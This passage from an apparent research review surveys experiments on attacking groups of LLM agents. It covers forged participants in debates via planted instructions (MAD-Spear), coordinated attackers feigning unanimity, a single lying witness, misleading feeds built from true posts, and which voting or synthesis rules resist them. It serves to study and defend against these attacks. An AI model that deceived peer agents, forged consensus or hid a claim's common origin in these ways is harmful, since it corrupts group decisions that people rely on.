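Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials with twelve models in eight subject areas. They found that a model adopts a wrong answer more readily if it already considered that answer likely. Their explanation starts from the odds the model gives to a wrong answer, relative to the correct one, before it sees any message. A message proposing the wrong answer changes these to

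final odds = (initial odds)^w × k,

where k is the push from the message and w is the weight of the model's initial view. An ideal reasoner has w = 1. In the arithmetic tests, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 for all nine models measured.

In their example, 4 × 28 + 15, the correct answer is 127. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model initially gives 127 a probability of 60%, the tempting error 137 a probability of 20%, and 138 only 0.2%. The initial odds relative to the correct answer are then 1/3 for 137 and 1/300 for 138. With w = 0.4 and k = 5, a message proposing 137 raises its odds to 3.2, so it overtakes the correct answer, while one proposing 138 raises its odds to only 0.51. With w = 1, the odds would be 1.7 and 0.017. The low weight on the initial view therefore raises the odds of both errors. The increase is proportionally far larger for the implausible 138, although 137 remains ahead.

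Kawada and Kellis found that a source that makes the model's own typical mistakes does more harm than one that makes random mistakes equally often. This is a problem for groups of similar agents. An attacker could look for such mistakes by asking the same model the question many times.

They also report that the combined effect of successive pieces of evidence was smaller than the sum of their separate effects and depended on their order. The formula may explain this. If each copy acts on the odds left by the previous one, with w and k unchanged, the example continues as follows.

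| Copies of the message | Odds of 137 against 127 | Odds of 138 against 127 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

Each new copy weakens the effect of both the earlier copies and the model's initial view, so the odds level off. One copy is enough for the plausible error and two for the implausible one, and copies beyond the third or fourth have little effect. These results come from putting invented values into the formula, not from measurement, and a model that recognised the copies might respond differently.

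A model's ability to spot an error does not reliably stop it from adopting that error. On logic problems, models that correctly rejected an invalid answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer in 93% to 100% of cases when it was presented as outside evidence. The models Zhang and colleagues tested similarly identified the better source and then ignored it.

### Repetition in a simulated news feed

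People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Familiarity can also raise ratings in general, so that a repeated statement seems more important or interesting as well, which is called the mere exposure effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested which of the two occurs in four small models that played social media users.

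A model read five news feeds of four posts each and decided whether to comment on each post, share it or ignore it. One statement appeared in every feed, while all the others appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The table shows how much higher it rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
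|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, which suggests an illusory truth effect. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, so general familiarity explains its results better. Llama's truth ratings barely rose, and GPT-5-nano's did not change significantly. The difference between Gemma and Qwen may not matter much to an attacker, since both models rated the repeated statements about one point truer.

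Repetition raised truth ratings most for statements that a model had considered false. In Bouleimen and colleagues' fitted equation, it raises Gemma's rating from 2 to about 3.6, but only from 6 to about 6.1. They checked that the upper limit of the scale does not explain this difference. The result is compatible with Kawada and Kellis's finding that plausible errors are more persuasive, because in both studies' equations the implausible statement gains more but the plausible one still ends up higher.

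The experiment compared five appearances with none, so the first appearance may have caused the whole increase. The models also reacted to the posts before rating them, so a model that had shared a statement may have given it a higher rating consistent with that choice. Differences between the feeds of surrounding posts accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, while repetition, the type of rating and the choice of model together accounted for only 6%.

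### Why the results differ

Models respond differently to repeated and copied evidence even when the task and wording are the same. Haiku and Opus differed on identical questions about the two sources, and Gemma and GPT-5-nano differed on the same news-feed task. Size and release date don't fully explain these differences, since GPT-5.4 almost ignored repeated reports and Claude Opus 4.7, another large model released in 2026, did not.

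Claude Opus probably did so much better in Shao and colleagues' study than in Zhang and colleagues' because the tasks differed. Shao and colleagues gave it every probability it needed to calculate the answer, while Zhang and colleagues left it to judge how much a repeated report was worth. The studies also used different versions, Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.7 respectively, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact correlation with a verbal description, Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases. No model could have matched it reliably without the exact correlation, and Opus still gave agreeing reports roughly the right weight (1.86 instead of 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3).

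The wording of a scenario can affect the results as much as the choice of model. Adding irrelevant text to Zhang and colleagues' scenarios raised the effect of a separate observation on Qwen3.6-27B from 28.6 to 42.6 points, while restating the relevant facts in prose lowered it to 14.8. Because the effect varies this much, it is risky to apply any one of these figures to a different system.

### What this implies for a flood of paraphrases

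None of the four studies tested a flood of paraphrases with a hidden common origin, so the discussion after this paragraph is inference. Shao and colleagues used at most three reports per source, Zhang and colleagues' key comparison used two messages, and Bouleimen and colleagues repeated one statement five times.

If the agents can see that the paraphrases share an origin, the best current models will probably give them little extra weight, at least when they have time to reason. Weaker models may count many of them as separate evidence. The twenty copies of the audit would then be a serious threat to a group of small, fast models and a minor one to a group of strong models.

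An attacker would hide the paraphrases' common origin so that they looked like separate observations, which had the largest effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.4 hardly moved when a second speaker passed on the same observation, but it moved 75 points when the second speaker had a separate one. The models that respond most to independence may therefore be the easiest to fool with false claims of it. Apparent independence may also explain why distinct peers were so persuasive in the experiments on opposing answers, where the model was not told that the peers shared a source.

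The effect of a very large flood is harder to predict. A model that treats every paraphrase as independent evidence should become more confident with each one, without limit. Under Kawada and Kellis's formula, the first few paraphrases cause nearly all the damage. An experiment could test which prediction is closer by increasing the number of unlabelled paraphrases from one to twenty while keeping the honest evidence fixed.

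## Experiments on groups that discuss under attack

When a single model reads a fixed set of answers, its mistake doesn't spread to other agents. In a debate, an honest agent that switches to a wrong answer passes the mistake on in the next round, while one that keeps its correct answer may persuade others to return to it. A flood could therefore harm a live group either more or less than a lone reader.

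### One agent that writes as several

The MAD-Spear experiments of Cui and Du are the most direct test of forged participants in a live debate. Groups of four agents debated for three rounds. Some agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and others on Moonshot v1, a conventional model. The attacker took over one DeepSeek-R1 agent by planting instructions in material the agent consulted.

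The compromised agent ignores its peers and writes a solution whose result is slightly wrong, leaving out the steps that would expose the error. It then repeats the solution twice in the format of other agents' answers, so that three agents seem to have reached the same result. It ends the message by claiming that a hundred highly regarded agents share this result and are certain of it. Forging participants inside one message avoids the fixed limit on how many messages each agent in a debate receives, whereas messages from real extra participants would have to compete with those from honest ones.

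The arithmetic questions are word problems at increasing levels of numerical difficulty, and the logical fallacies come from the MMLU exam questions.

| Questions and group | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic level 3, mixed models | 100% | 60% |
| Arithmetic level 4, mixed models | 100% | 26.67% |
| Logical fallacies, mixed models | 86.67% | 46.67% |
| Logical fallacies, all agents on Qwen1.5-32B | 94% | 78% |

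(The 60% follows from the average success rate that Cui and Du give for levels 3 and 4 together.)

The paper doesn't report the number of questions, but every percentage for the mixed group matches a whole number of correct answers out of 15. 26.67% would be 4 correct answers, 46.67% would be 7 and 86.67% would be 13. A multiple of 15 questions would also fit. With 15 questions, chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 15 correct answers to 4, but the true accuracy under attack could be anywhere from about 11% to 52%. The fall from 13 to 7 would be borderline statistically significant.

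The attack also deprived the mixed group of a strong honest agent, since the agent it compromised ran on DeepSeek-R1. With no attacker, the mixed group averaged 93% on arithmetic, while four Moonshot agents averaged about 60%, so much of the mixed group's accuracy came from DeepSeek-R1. When every agent ran on the same model, the compromised one was no better than the rest, and accuracy on logical fallacies fell by 16 points, compared with 40 in the mixed group. The two groups differ in other ways, but the gap fits the result of Nilayam and colleagues, who traced much of the apparent damage from a hostile agent to the loss of an honest one's help.

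The number of forged agents can't explain the rest on its own. Suppose the three honest agents all start with the right answer. In Cui and Du's formula, the compromised agent reduces the safety margin to 3 − 1 = 2, and the two imitated agents reduce it to 0. That is only a tie, and the attack is supposed to work by making the margin negative. The rest of the effect may have come from honest agents that were wrong from the start, from the hundred claimed supporters, or from the claims of certainty and high standing. The experiment did not vary these factors separately.

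The comparison attack also doesn't help to separate the effect of the invented supporters from the effect of the wrong answer itself. It instructs an agent to repeat its last action over and over, and doesn't promote any answer. Its success rate on arithmetic levels 3 and 4 was 6.67%, compared with 56.66% for MAD-Spear. A better comparison would be a compromised agent that gives the same wrong answer once, without invented supporters. Cui and Du also define success as one minus accuracy, so a debate counts as a success even if it ends on a different wrong answer from the one the attacker promoted.

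Cui and Du repeated the level 3 test with one compromised agent among six and found the attack no weaker than with one among four. If they again imitated half as many agents as the group contained, the five honest agents still outnumbered the one compromised and three imitated agents by one. They attribute the attack's continued strength to the part of the message that makes the false answers credible, which would mean that credibility made up for a shortage of numbers.

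The attack also made debates longer. On arithmetic levels 3 and 4, they grew from 26,900 tokens (the units in which models process text) to about 85,100. Cui and Du found that honest agents kept rechecking their work after reading contradictory answers. Some of the increase must come from the forged message, which contains the same solution three times and counts towards the total. Adding rounds gave no protection, and the agents were less likely to have converged on the right answer after four rounds than after three.

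Reasoning models resisted better than conventional models. They tended to trust their own first answer when their peers disagreed, while conventional models more often followed the others. Cui and Du base this on the agents' written reasoning and give no success rates for the two types. The finding agrees with the results for o4-mini, which withstood hostile peers much better than GPT-4o when it could check its answer against the text.

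### Attackers who work together

Forged participants agree with one another automatically, but separate attackers have to coordinate. *GroupGuard* measures how much coordination helps a fixed number of attackers. Five agents, two of them hostile, discussed each question for up to three rounds. In the independent attacks, the hostile agents either stated false facts confidently or had instructions that gave them disruptive personalities. In the coordinated attacks, they endorsed each other to feign unanimity, discredited one chosen agent, or rejected everything the others wrote. The table gives the average success rate over five sets of 100 questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and programming.

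| Attack by two of five agents | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, false facts | 31.6% | 32.4% | 47.4% |
| Independent, disruptive personalities | 28.0% | 32.8% | 26.8% |
| Coordinated, feigned unanimity | 46.4% | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| Coordinated, discrediting one agent | 42.8% | 50.6% | 47.8% |
| Coordinated, rejecting all outsiders | 43.8% | 43.8% | 54.4% |

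Every row has three honest agents and two hostile ones, so the differences between rows can't come from having fewer honest agents. Attackers who feigned unanimity succeeded more often than attackers who gave independent false facts, by 15 percentage points with DeepSeek-V3.1, 20 with Qwen3-32B and 6 with Qwen3-235B. The gain for Qwen3-235B came mostly from programming, where the attackers' success rate rose from 34% to 56%. On the other four sets the gain averaged about 2 points, and on one set of arithmetic problems the independent attackers did better, at 53% to 46%. Discrediting one agent added almost nothing with Qwen3-235B.

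Part of the advantage may come from vote-counting. Suppose that three honest agents have the right answer and the group takes the most common one. If both attackers back the same wrong answer and persuade one honest agent, the wrong answer wins by three to two. If they back different wrong answers, persuading one honest agent produces only a tie, with two votes each for the right answer and one of the wrong ones. In the example that illustrates *GroupGuard*'s independent attack, the two attackers make unrelated arguments, so they may often have split their votes. To isolate social pressure, an experiment would have to assign the same wrong answer to both pairs of attackers and let the members of only one pair endorse each other.

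The success rates probably include some questions that the group would have got wrong anyway. DeepSeek-V3.1 can't have had many of these, because its accuracy returned to 94.2% on average once the researchers excluded the attackers that feigned unanimity.

Coordinated attacks also succeeded more than 43% of the time in star-shaped and layered networks, where agents read messages from only some of the others. It is unclear how much protection these networks gave. *GroupGuard* reports a peak success rate of 57.2% when all agents read each other's messages, but its main results, from the same arrangement, contain no average above 54.4%.

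In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Two coordinated attackers did less damage than one attacker alone, so coordination seems at first to have weakened the attack.

| | No attacker | One attacker | Two coordinated attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims injected | 0 | 2,720 | 2,185 |
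| Injected claims as a share of all claims | 0 | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False claims in the agents' answers | 1.8% | 12.8% | 9.7% |
| Accuracy in the main comparison | 98.6% | 78.1% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy in a second comparison | 98.2% | 78.6% | 81.7% |

The lone attacker injected about a quarter more false claims than the pair did together, and the share of false claims in the answers was about a third higher. The damage therefore rose with the number of false claims injected rather than the number of attackers, though two attacks are too few to establish a pattern. The answers contained only slightly more false claims than the attackers injected, so honest agents may have added few if the count includes the attackers' own statements.

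These results need caution because they come from a preprint by a single researcher, and its two comparisons differ by almost 9 points in accuracy for what appears to be the same coordinated attack. Without any defence, false claims were more common in networks with a few highly connected agents (13.9%) than in a ring where each agent reads only its neighbours (9.1%). This finding fits that of Abedini and colleagues, who found that an attacker did most harm at the hub of a star network.

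### One false witness

In most of these experiments, an honest agent could in principle work out the answer alone. When each agent holds only part of the evidence, it has to rely on the others, and a single liar may be enough to mislead the group. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 short stories in which characters move an object from place to place.

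In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and finally back to the green pantry. Five agents play the characters. None of them sees every move, but together they know enough to work out where the turnip ends up. Two of them, Hannah and Lucas, see the last move. In the honest version, both report it. In the deceptive version, Hannah knows the right answer but invents a further move back to the green bottle. In other stories, the liar instead makes an old location look more recent than the true one.

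The agents vote privately before reading any reports, after reading them, and after each of three rounds of discussion, and may vote "unknown". Yan and colleagues exclude the liar's vote, and the same character's vote in the honest version, and require three of the other four agents for a majority. They ran all 120 stories with groups built on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok-4.5, for a total of 360 runs of each version.

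A truthful majority emerged in 72.50% of the honest runs and 14.17% of the deceptive ones. Majorities for the liar's location accounted for about 39 of the 58 percentage points lost, and groups that reached no conclusion accounted for about 20. Skill at pooling honest evidence did not protect a group from a liar. Grok-4.5 produced the most truthful majorities without a liar and the fewest with one.

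Most of the damage came before the discussion. Once the agents had read the reports, the gap between the two versions was already 49 points, or 85% of its final size. This differs from the Friedkin–Johnsen account, in which a lone attacker succeeds by building up influence over many rounds. The discussion then pushed each group further in its initial direction. Over three rounds, truthful majorities became 11 points more common in honest groups, and majorities for the false location became 16 points more common in deceived ones.

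Lucas gave the same truthful report in both versions, and the three agents who had not seen the last move mentioned it about as often as they mentioned Hannah's. Yet they adopted the false report in 71% of their statements and the true one in 25%.

The agents were not necessarily careless. Hannah's extra move doesn't contradict what Lucas saw, because it supposedly happened afterwards, so someone who trusted both witnesses would conclude that the turnip was in the green bottle. The liar was persuasive because the false report fitted the honest evidence. Such a report would be much harder to write if every agent could check the final location.

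### False evidence or missing evidence

A key witness who lies also withholds the truth, so the experiment resembles a replacement design. Yan and colleagues separated the effects of lying and withholding in a further test with GPT-5.5, in which the witness left before the discussion. When she left without giving any information, the other four agents still reached a truthful majority in 93 of 120 runs. This was similar to the result when she gave a true report, so losing her evidence made little difference. When she gave a false report before leaving, the number of truthful majorities fell to 37.

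False evidence therefore caused nearly all the harm here, whereas in Nilayam and colleagues' mathematics debates, losing an honest agent's help could account for most of it. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Yan and colleagues wrote their stories so that the remaining agents had enough information without the key witness. Nilayam and colleagues removed an agent that ran on a different model and corrected mistakes the others shared.

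The results were similar whether the false witness left or stayed and argued for three rounds, so her own repetition added little. Honest agents kept repeating the false report after she left. In the last round, 273 honest agents across the 120 runs still cited it, and 197 of them adopted its location. An honest agent that passes on a false report looks like a second source, much like the second speaker in Zhang and colleagues' experiment who had nothing new to add.

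When the liar stayed, Yan and colleagues also counted the steps each report took to reach an agent. A direct reference to the original report counts as one step, a reference to that reference as two, and so on. By the last round, agents who carried only the false evidence had received it through 2.66 steps on average, compared with 1.33 for those who carried only the true evidence. By then, 58% of the agents in this analysis carried both, but fewer than 45% of that group voted for the truth, so receiving the true evidence often failed to correct the error.

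The liar was in an unusually strong position, as one of only two agents who saw the decisive event. The models also used little or no extended reasoning, and more reasoning might have made them more suspicious. The experiment shows that an attacker in such a position doesn't need volume, but it didn't test how much a second or third false witness would add. Extra attackers did increase the harm in Huang and colleagues' chatroom, where the honest agents did not depend on one witness.

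### Experiments from 2024

Earlier work had found that one persistent attacker could mislead a small group. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) put one adversary into a debate of three agents that ended in a majority vote. They gave the adversary a wrong answer and, after each round, reminded it to keep defending that answer. Between the first and the last of three rounds, GPT-3.5 groups lost 20 to 30 percentage points of accuracy on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The accuracy of GPT-4o groups changed by between −6 and +9 points.

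Every agent in a group apparently ran on the same model, so the result can't show whether GPT-4o was better at resisting false arguments or worse at making them.

Amayuelas and colleagues then found that more convincing arguments made the attack more harmful, even when the number of messages stayed the same. Their adversary wrote several drafts in each round and sent the one that another model rated most convincing. On questions about common misconceptions, this increased the loss for GPT-3.5 from 26 to 32 points and turned a gain of 3 points for GPT-4o into a loss of 5.

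Ju and colleagues used no hostile instructions in their attack, but altered one agent's parameters so that it stated a false claim as true and tended to support what it said with detailed evidence. Five agents then talked for three rounds. With Vicuna 7B, an open-weight model that was small even at the time, 42% of the honest agents' answers after the discussion contained the false claim.

The false fact also affected answers given after the conversation. Ju and colleagues cut each discussion into 15 pieces and stored them in a searchable archive, which honest agents later used to answer questions. When Vicuna retrieved one piece, 27% of its answers were false, and when it retrieved ten, 40.5% were. With Llama 3 8B, the rate was 40.4% in both cases. One altered agent can thus leave behind many apparently separate documents, but retrieving more of them does not make every model answer falsely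 more often.

### Whether a larger group dilutes an attack

An attacker's share of the conversation falls from a half when it speaks with one honest agent to a tenth when it speaks with nine. Ju and colleagues varied this share by changing the size of a group of Vicuna 7B agents while keeping one altered agent in each group.

| Agents in the group | False answers from honest agents | False answers from the altered agent |
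|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.8% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 42.3% | 62.7% |
| 10 | 28.8% | 51.1% |

Larger groups weakened the attack, but by much less than the attacker's share of the group shrank. The attack's effect hardly changed between two agents and five. If each answer counted as a vote, the false answer would receive on average 46% of the votes in groups of five and 31% in groups of ten.

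Even this overstates the protection, because the altered agent gave the false answer less often in the larger group. Ju and colleagues had changed the agent's belief without ordering it to defend it, so nine honest peers could sometimes persuade it to change its answer. An attacker who never gives in would keep giving the false answer in a group of any size. Honest agents gave 69 false answers for every 100 from the altered agent in groups of two and 56 in groups of ten, a much smaller decline.

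Other studies also leave the benefit of larger groups uncertain. Amayuelas and colleagues report that adding agents had a limited effect, which fits Huang and colleagues' comparison of pairs with groups of ten. Abedini and colleagues, however, generally found larger groups harder to mislead.

*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* found that a larger group may give no protection if the share of agents under attack stays the same. By forging participants, an attacker can keep up with a growing group with little effort. Suppose one of ten agents is hostile and the other nine are right. The margin in Cui and Du's formula is then 8, and the attacker must imitate nine agents to make it negative. With four agents, one of them hostile, the attacker must imitate three, so the larger group only requires six more copies of the same solution in a single message.

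Cutting the number of messages that each agent reads could make this worse. If an honest agent in a group of ten reads three messages and one of them contains nine forged solutions, it sees two honest peers and nine apparent opponents. Cui and Du note that some debates limit reading in this way to save money, and they expect their attack to carry over to those debates.

Size gives even less protection when the attacker corrupts a source that everybody reads. In the following made-up example, each agent is right with probability 0.8, and a planted web page lowers this to 0.6. In one case the page misleads agents separately, so that different agents fall for it on different questions. In the other it misleads all of them on the same quarter of the questions and has no effect on the rest. (This also gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.)

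| Voters | No planted page | Page misleads agents separately | Page misleads all on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 71% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 98% | 75% |

A large majority vote repairs nearly all the damage when the page misleads agents separately. But if it misleads them together, the loss grows from 20 points with one voter to 25 with 101, because extra votes correct the agents' separate errors but not the shared one. The high correlations between language models' errors suggest that agents running on the same model and reading the same page are more likely to be misled together.

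New members therefore help most when they bring evidence that the attacker hasn't reached. Yan and colleagues added three honest observers who had no evidence of their own, since they had seen none of the moves. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a truthful majority in 32 runs, about as often as the original participants (31), but backed the liar's location in 18 runs instead of 51. When they joined the discussion, majorities for the liar's location in the whole group fell by 90%, but truthful majorities also became rarer. The observers cited both witnesses and seldom adopted either account, so the enlarged group was mostly undecided at the end.

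## Experiments that compare voting, judging and synthesis

Most experiments on live groups used one decision rule and varied the attack. To find out which rule best resists an attack, researchers have to apply several rules to the same answers. Few experiments have done this, and in those the attackers usually took over existing agents instead of adding new ones.

### Ranked ballots and random voters

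Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) began by surveying 52 multi-agent systems in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*. In 23 of them a single agent made the decision, and 13 used plurality or a variant such as unanimity. Most of the rest had no procedure for group decisions.

They then asked ten agents running on the same model to rank the options in multiple-choice questions without discussion. A program applied six voting rules to the rankings. Plurality and Borda work as described earlier. Bucklin voting counts first choices, then adds second and third choices until an option has a majority. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and passes its ballots to the voters' next choices. Minimax and ranked pairs compare the options two at a time. The researchers also tried range voting, in which agents score the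 options. Finally, they tried a judge, an extra agent that reads the ten ballots before it decides.

The choice among the six ranking rules made little difference when the agents were reliable. On the MMLU exam questions, groups of GPT-4 agents scored between 81.9% and 82.5%, compared with 75.6% for one agent picked at random.

Zhao and colleagues tested the robustness of the voting rules by replacing the ten GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents one by one with agents that voted at random. Under most rules, accuracy held steady until about four of the ten agents were random, then fell towards the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Plurality was robust compared with the more elaborate rules. This surprised the researchers, who offer no explanation.

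In a made-up example, four honest agents all rank the options in the order A, B, C, D, where A is correct, and six other agents submit random rankings. The table gives the probability that B overtakes A.

| Rule | B finishes ahead of A | B ties with A |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Pairwise comparison | 1.6% | 9.4% |
| Borda | 16.1% | 6.1% |

Under Borda, each honest ballot puts A one point ahead of B, while a random ballot can move the gap by up to three points. Under plurality, half of the random ballots name neither A nor B and leave the gap unchanged. Lower rankings therefore add more noise than information in this example. Real honest agents also disagree with one another, so the actual groups failed sooner than the group in this example would.

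Random failures do much less harm than coordinated flooding. Suppose there are four options and six honest agents split four to two for A over B. Four random voters add, on average, one vote to each option, so A still leads five to three. Four attackers who all vote for B make it six to four for B. Borda voting can fail with even fewer attackers. If seven honest agents rank A first and B second, three attackers who rank B first and A last are enough to make B win.

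In one condition of the same study, the extra agent read ten random ballots instead of the real ones. This is a rough test of a judge that receives only useless advice. The table gives accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | One agent at random | Plurality of ten | Judge, real ballots | Judge, random ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.6% | 82.5% | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.8% | 65.9% | 64.7% | 36.9% |
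| Llama 3 70B | 73.3% | 73.9% | 70.1% | 62.6% |
| Qwen 72B | 69.7% | 70.0% | 69.7% | 39.5% |

A plurality vote on ten random ballots would be right about 25% of the time, so every judge did better than a vote would have. GPT-4 mostly relied on its own knowledge, whereas GPT-3.5 and Qwen lost most of the benefit of theirs. The ballots were split among different answers, though, and ten ballots for the same wrong answer would probably have been more persuasive.

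This seems to conflict with another of the study's findings, that judging was the first rule to collapse as agents became unreliable. Zhao and colleagues explain that the whole system fails once the judge cannot judge reasonably, which suggests that the judge itself could become one of the random agents. A judge can therefore survive bad advice but is a single point of failure if an attacker controls it.

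### Consensus and longer discussion

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules without any attacker and kept the rest of the debate the same. Three agents with different expert roles, all running on Llama 3 8B, discussed each question. Under the three consensus rules, the debate ended when more than half, more than 66%, or all of the agents agreed on a proposed answer. Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted by choosing one answer, ranking the answers, dividing 25 points among them, or approving as many as they liked.

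The table gives average scores for both families of rules and for a single agent that reasoned step by step. The voting average leaves out approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision.

| Test | Single agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
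| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that voting suits reasoning tasks and consensus suits knowledge tasks, but the evidence is uneven. Voting's average lead of 13.2 points on reasoning comes almost entirely from SQuAD and MuSR, since voting and consensus tied on StrategyQA. The consensus lead on GPQA is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

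The paper suggests that consensus is harder to manipulate than voting because several agents check each statement, and it reports that plausible answers with small errors easily misled voters. The experiment included no attacker, so the claim about manipulation is a guess. Consensus debates ended after 1.42 rounds on average, so agents often accepted an answer almost at once, and a persuasive attacker who spoke early might benefit.

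Approval voting has a different weakness. It produced no decision in 59% of cases, because the agents tended to approve every answer and so created ties. These agents would also approve an attacker's proposal, and the attacker would then need very few votes of their own to break the tie.

Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the number of discussion rounds before a simple vote on StrategyQA, from one to ten. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, although it jumped between the ninth and the tenth. Three agents write three messages in one round and thirty in ten, so longer discussions required many more messages without clearly improving accuracy. When the number of rounds stayed at three, accuracy tended to rise slightly as agents were added.

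### A majority and a judge with the same misleading feed

In *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the attackers post only true statements but select and order them to suggest a false conclusion. Hu, Huang and colleagues built these feeds from real social media posts about six news events. For example, posts about the shooting at the magazine Charlie Hebdo described a police officer patrolling near the building and confronting the gunmen. Together, these posts led models to conclude that he was the first victim, although the journalists inside had died before him. The attackers published the posts from several accounts, which made them look like independent reports.

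Five readers running on the same model each studied the feed and then said whether they believed the false claim. Readers accepted it an average of 74.4% of the time across eight proprietary models and 70.6% across six open-weight models. Rates for individual models ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku.

Hu and colleagues then compared two ways to reach a final decision. A majority vote accepted the claim if at least three of the five readers did. A judge instead read the original feed together with the five readers' reports. Both accepted the false claim in well over half of cases, the judge modestly less often. In six worked examples, one for each event, the majority accepted five false claims and the judge four. The judge rejected a claim about the gunman in the Ottawa shooting that four of the five readers had accepted. (The accompanying text says that both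 rules failed in five of the six, but the table of examples shows otherwise.)

The vote was unlikely to help much. If each reader has a 74.4% chance of accepting a false claim and the readers err independently, a majority of five accepts it 89% of the time. At Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 42.4%, a majority would accept it 36% of the time. Five readers with the same model and feed are far from independent, so a vote probably changes the acceptance rate less than this in either direction.

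The judge's small advantage does not show how well judges resist flooding in general, because Hu and colleagues' judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had accepted 76.8% of the false claims when it served as a reader. The judge also always saw the readers' reports. Comparing it with a judge that read only the feed would have shown whether the reports helped it or passed on the readers' mistakes. More reasoning might not help the judge, because telling two models to reason step by step raised the attack's success against them by 3.1 and 4.7 points.

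The study also varied the number of posts from 1 to 20, using GPT-4.1-mini and the Charlie Hebdo event. The attack worked best with 11 to 15 posts and less well with fewer than 6 or more than 15. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to contradictions and overload. This is one of the few direct tests of volume, and it suggests that a larger flood is not always more effective. However, the posts differed in content and had to fit together into one story, a constraint that would not apply to copies of a single claim.

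### Synthesis with hostile contributors

In a mixture of agents, several models answer a question and another model combines their answers, sometimes over several layers. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) measured how a deceptive contributor affects such a system. It used AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judging model compares a system's answers with those of a reference model. With six agents in three layers, Llama 3.1 70B had a win rate of 49.2% after a correction for answer length. One deceptive agent reduced this to 37.9%, which eliminated the benefit of using several agents. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy fell by 48.5%.

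The election of the doge, the head of the Venetian republic, partly inspired the study's defences. Venice alternated votes with drawing lots, which made it hard to know in advance whom to bribe. The defences need no examples with known answers and recovered most of the lost performance. This result is encouraging for synthesis, but a method that withstands one deceiver may fail when deceivers outnumber honest contributors. If it favours answers that resemble one another, for instance, a group of matching false answers could look more trustworthy than the honest ones.

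In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) compared synthesis directly with voting under attack. Their groups consisted of Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. One or two of the three agents received hostile instructions, along with the correct answer so that they could argue against it. The vote used each agent's first answer. The synthesiser read what the agents wrote and produced its own answer. The table gives accuracy on true-or-false claims, PubMedQA (medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe) and MMLU.

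| Questions and rule | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, majority vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| Claims, synthesis | 71.8% | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| PubMedQA, majority vote | 61.9% | 44.2% | 20.9% |
| PubMedQA, synthesis | 60.7% | 38.0% | 22.7% |
| MMLU, majority vote | 77.0% | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| MMLU, synthesis | 64.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |

Voting did slightly better than synthesis on two of the three sets when there was one attacker, but synthesis did better on all three when there were two. Two attackers who agree always win a vote among three agents, but a synthesiser can side with the remaining honest agent or rely on its own knowledge. The synthesiser ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a stronger model than any of the three agents, so its advantage may come from the model rather than from synthesis itself.

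The apparent improvement of synthesis on MMLU under attack comes from a scoring problem. Without an attacker, the synthesiser chose none of the options in about 15% of its answers, and the researchers marked these as wrong. Under attack, it almost always chose an option. Excluding the answers with no choice, its accuracy without an attacker was about 75%.

This is a replacement design, so the drop from 73.4% to 57.3% includes the loss of an honest vote.

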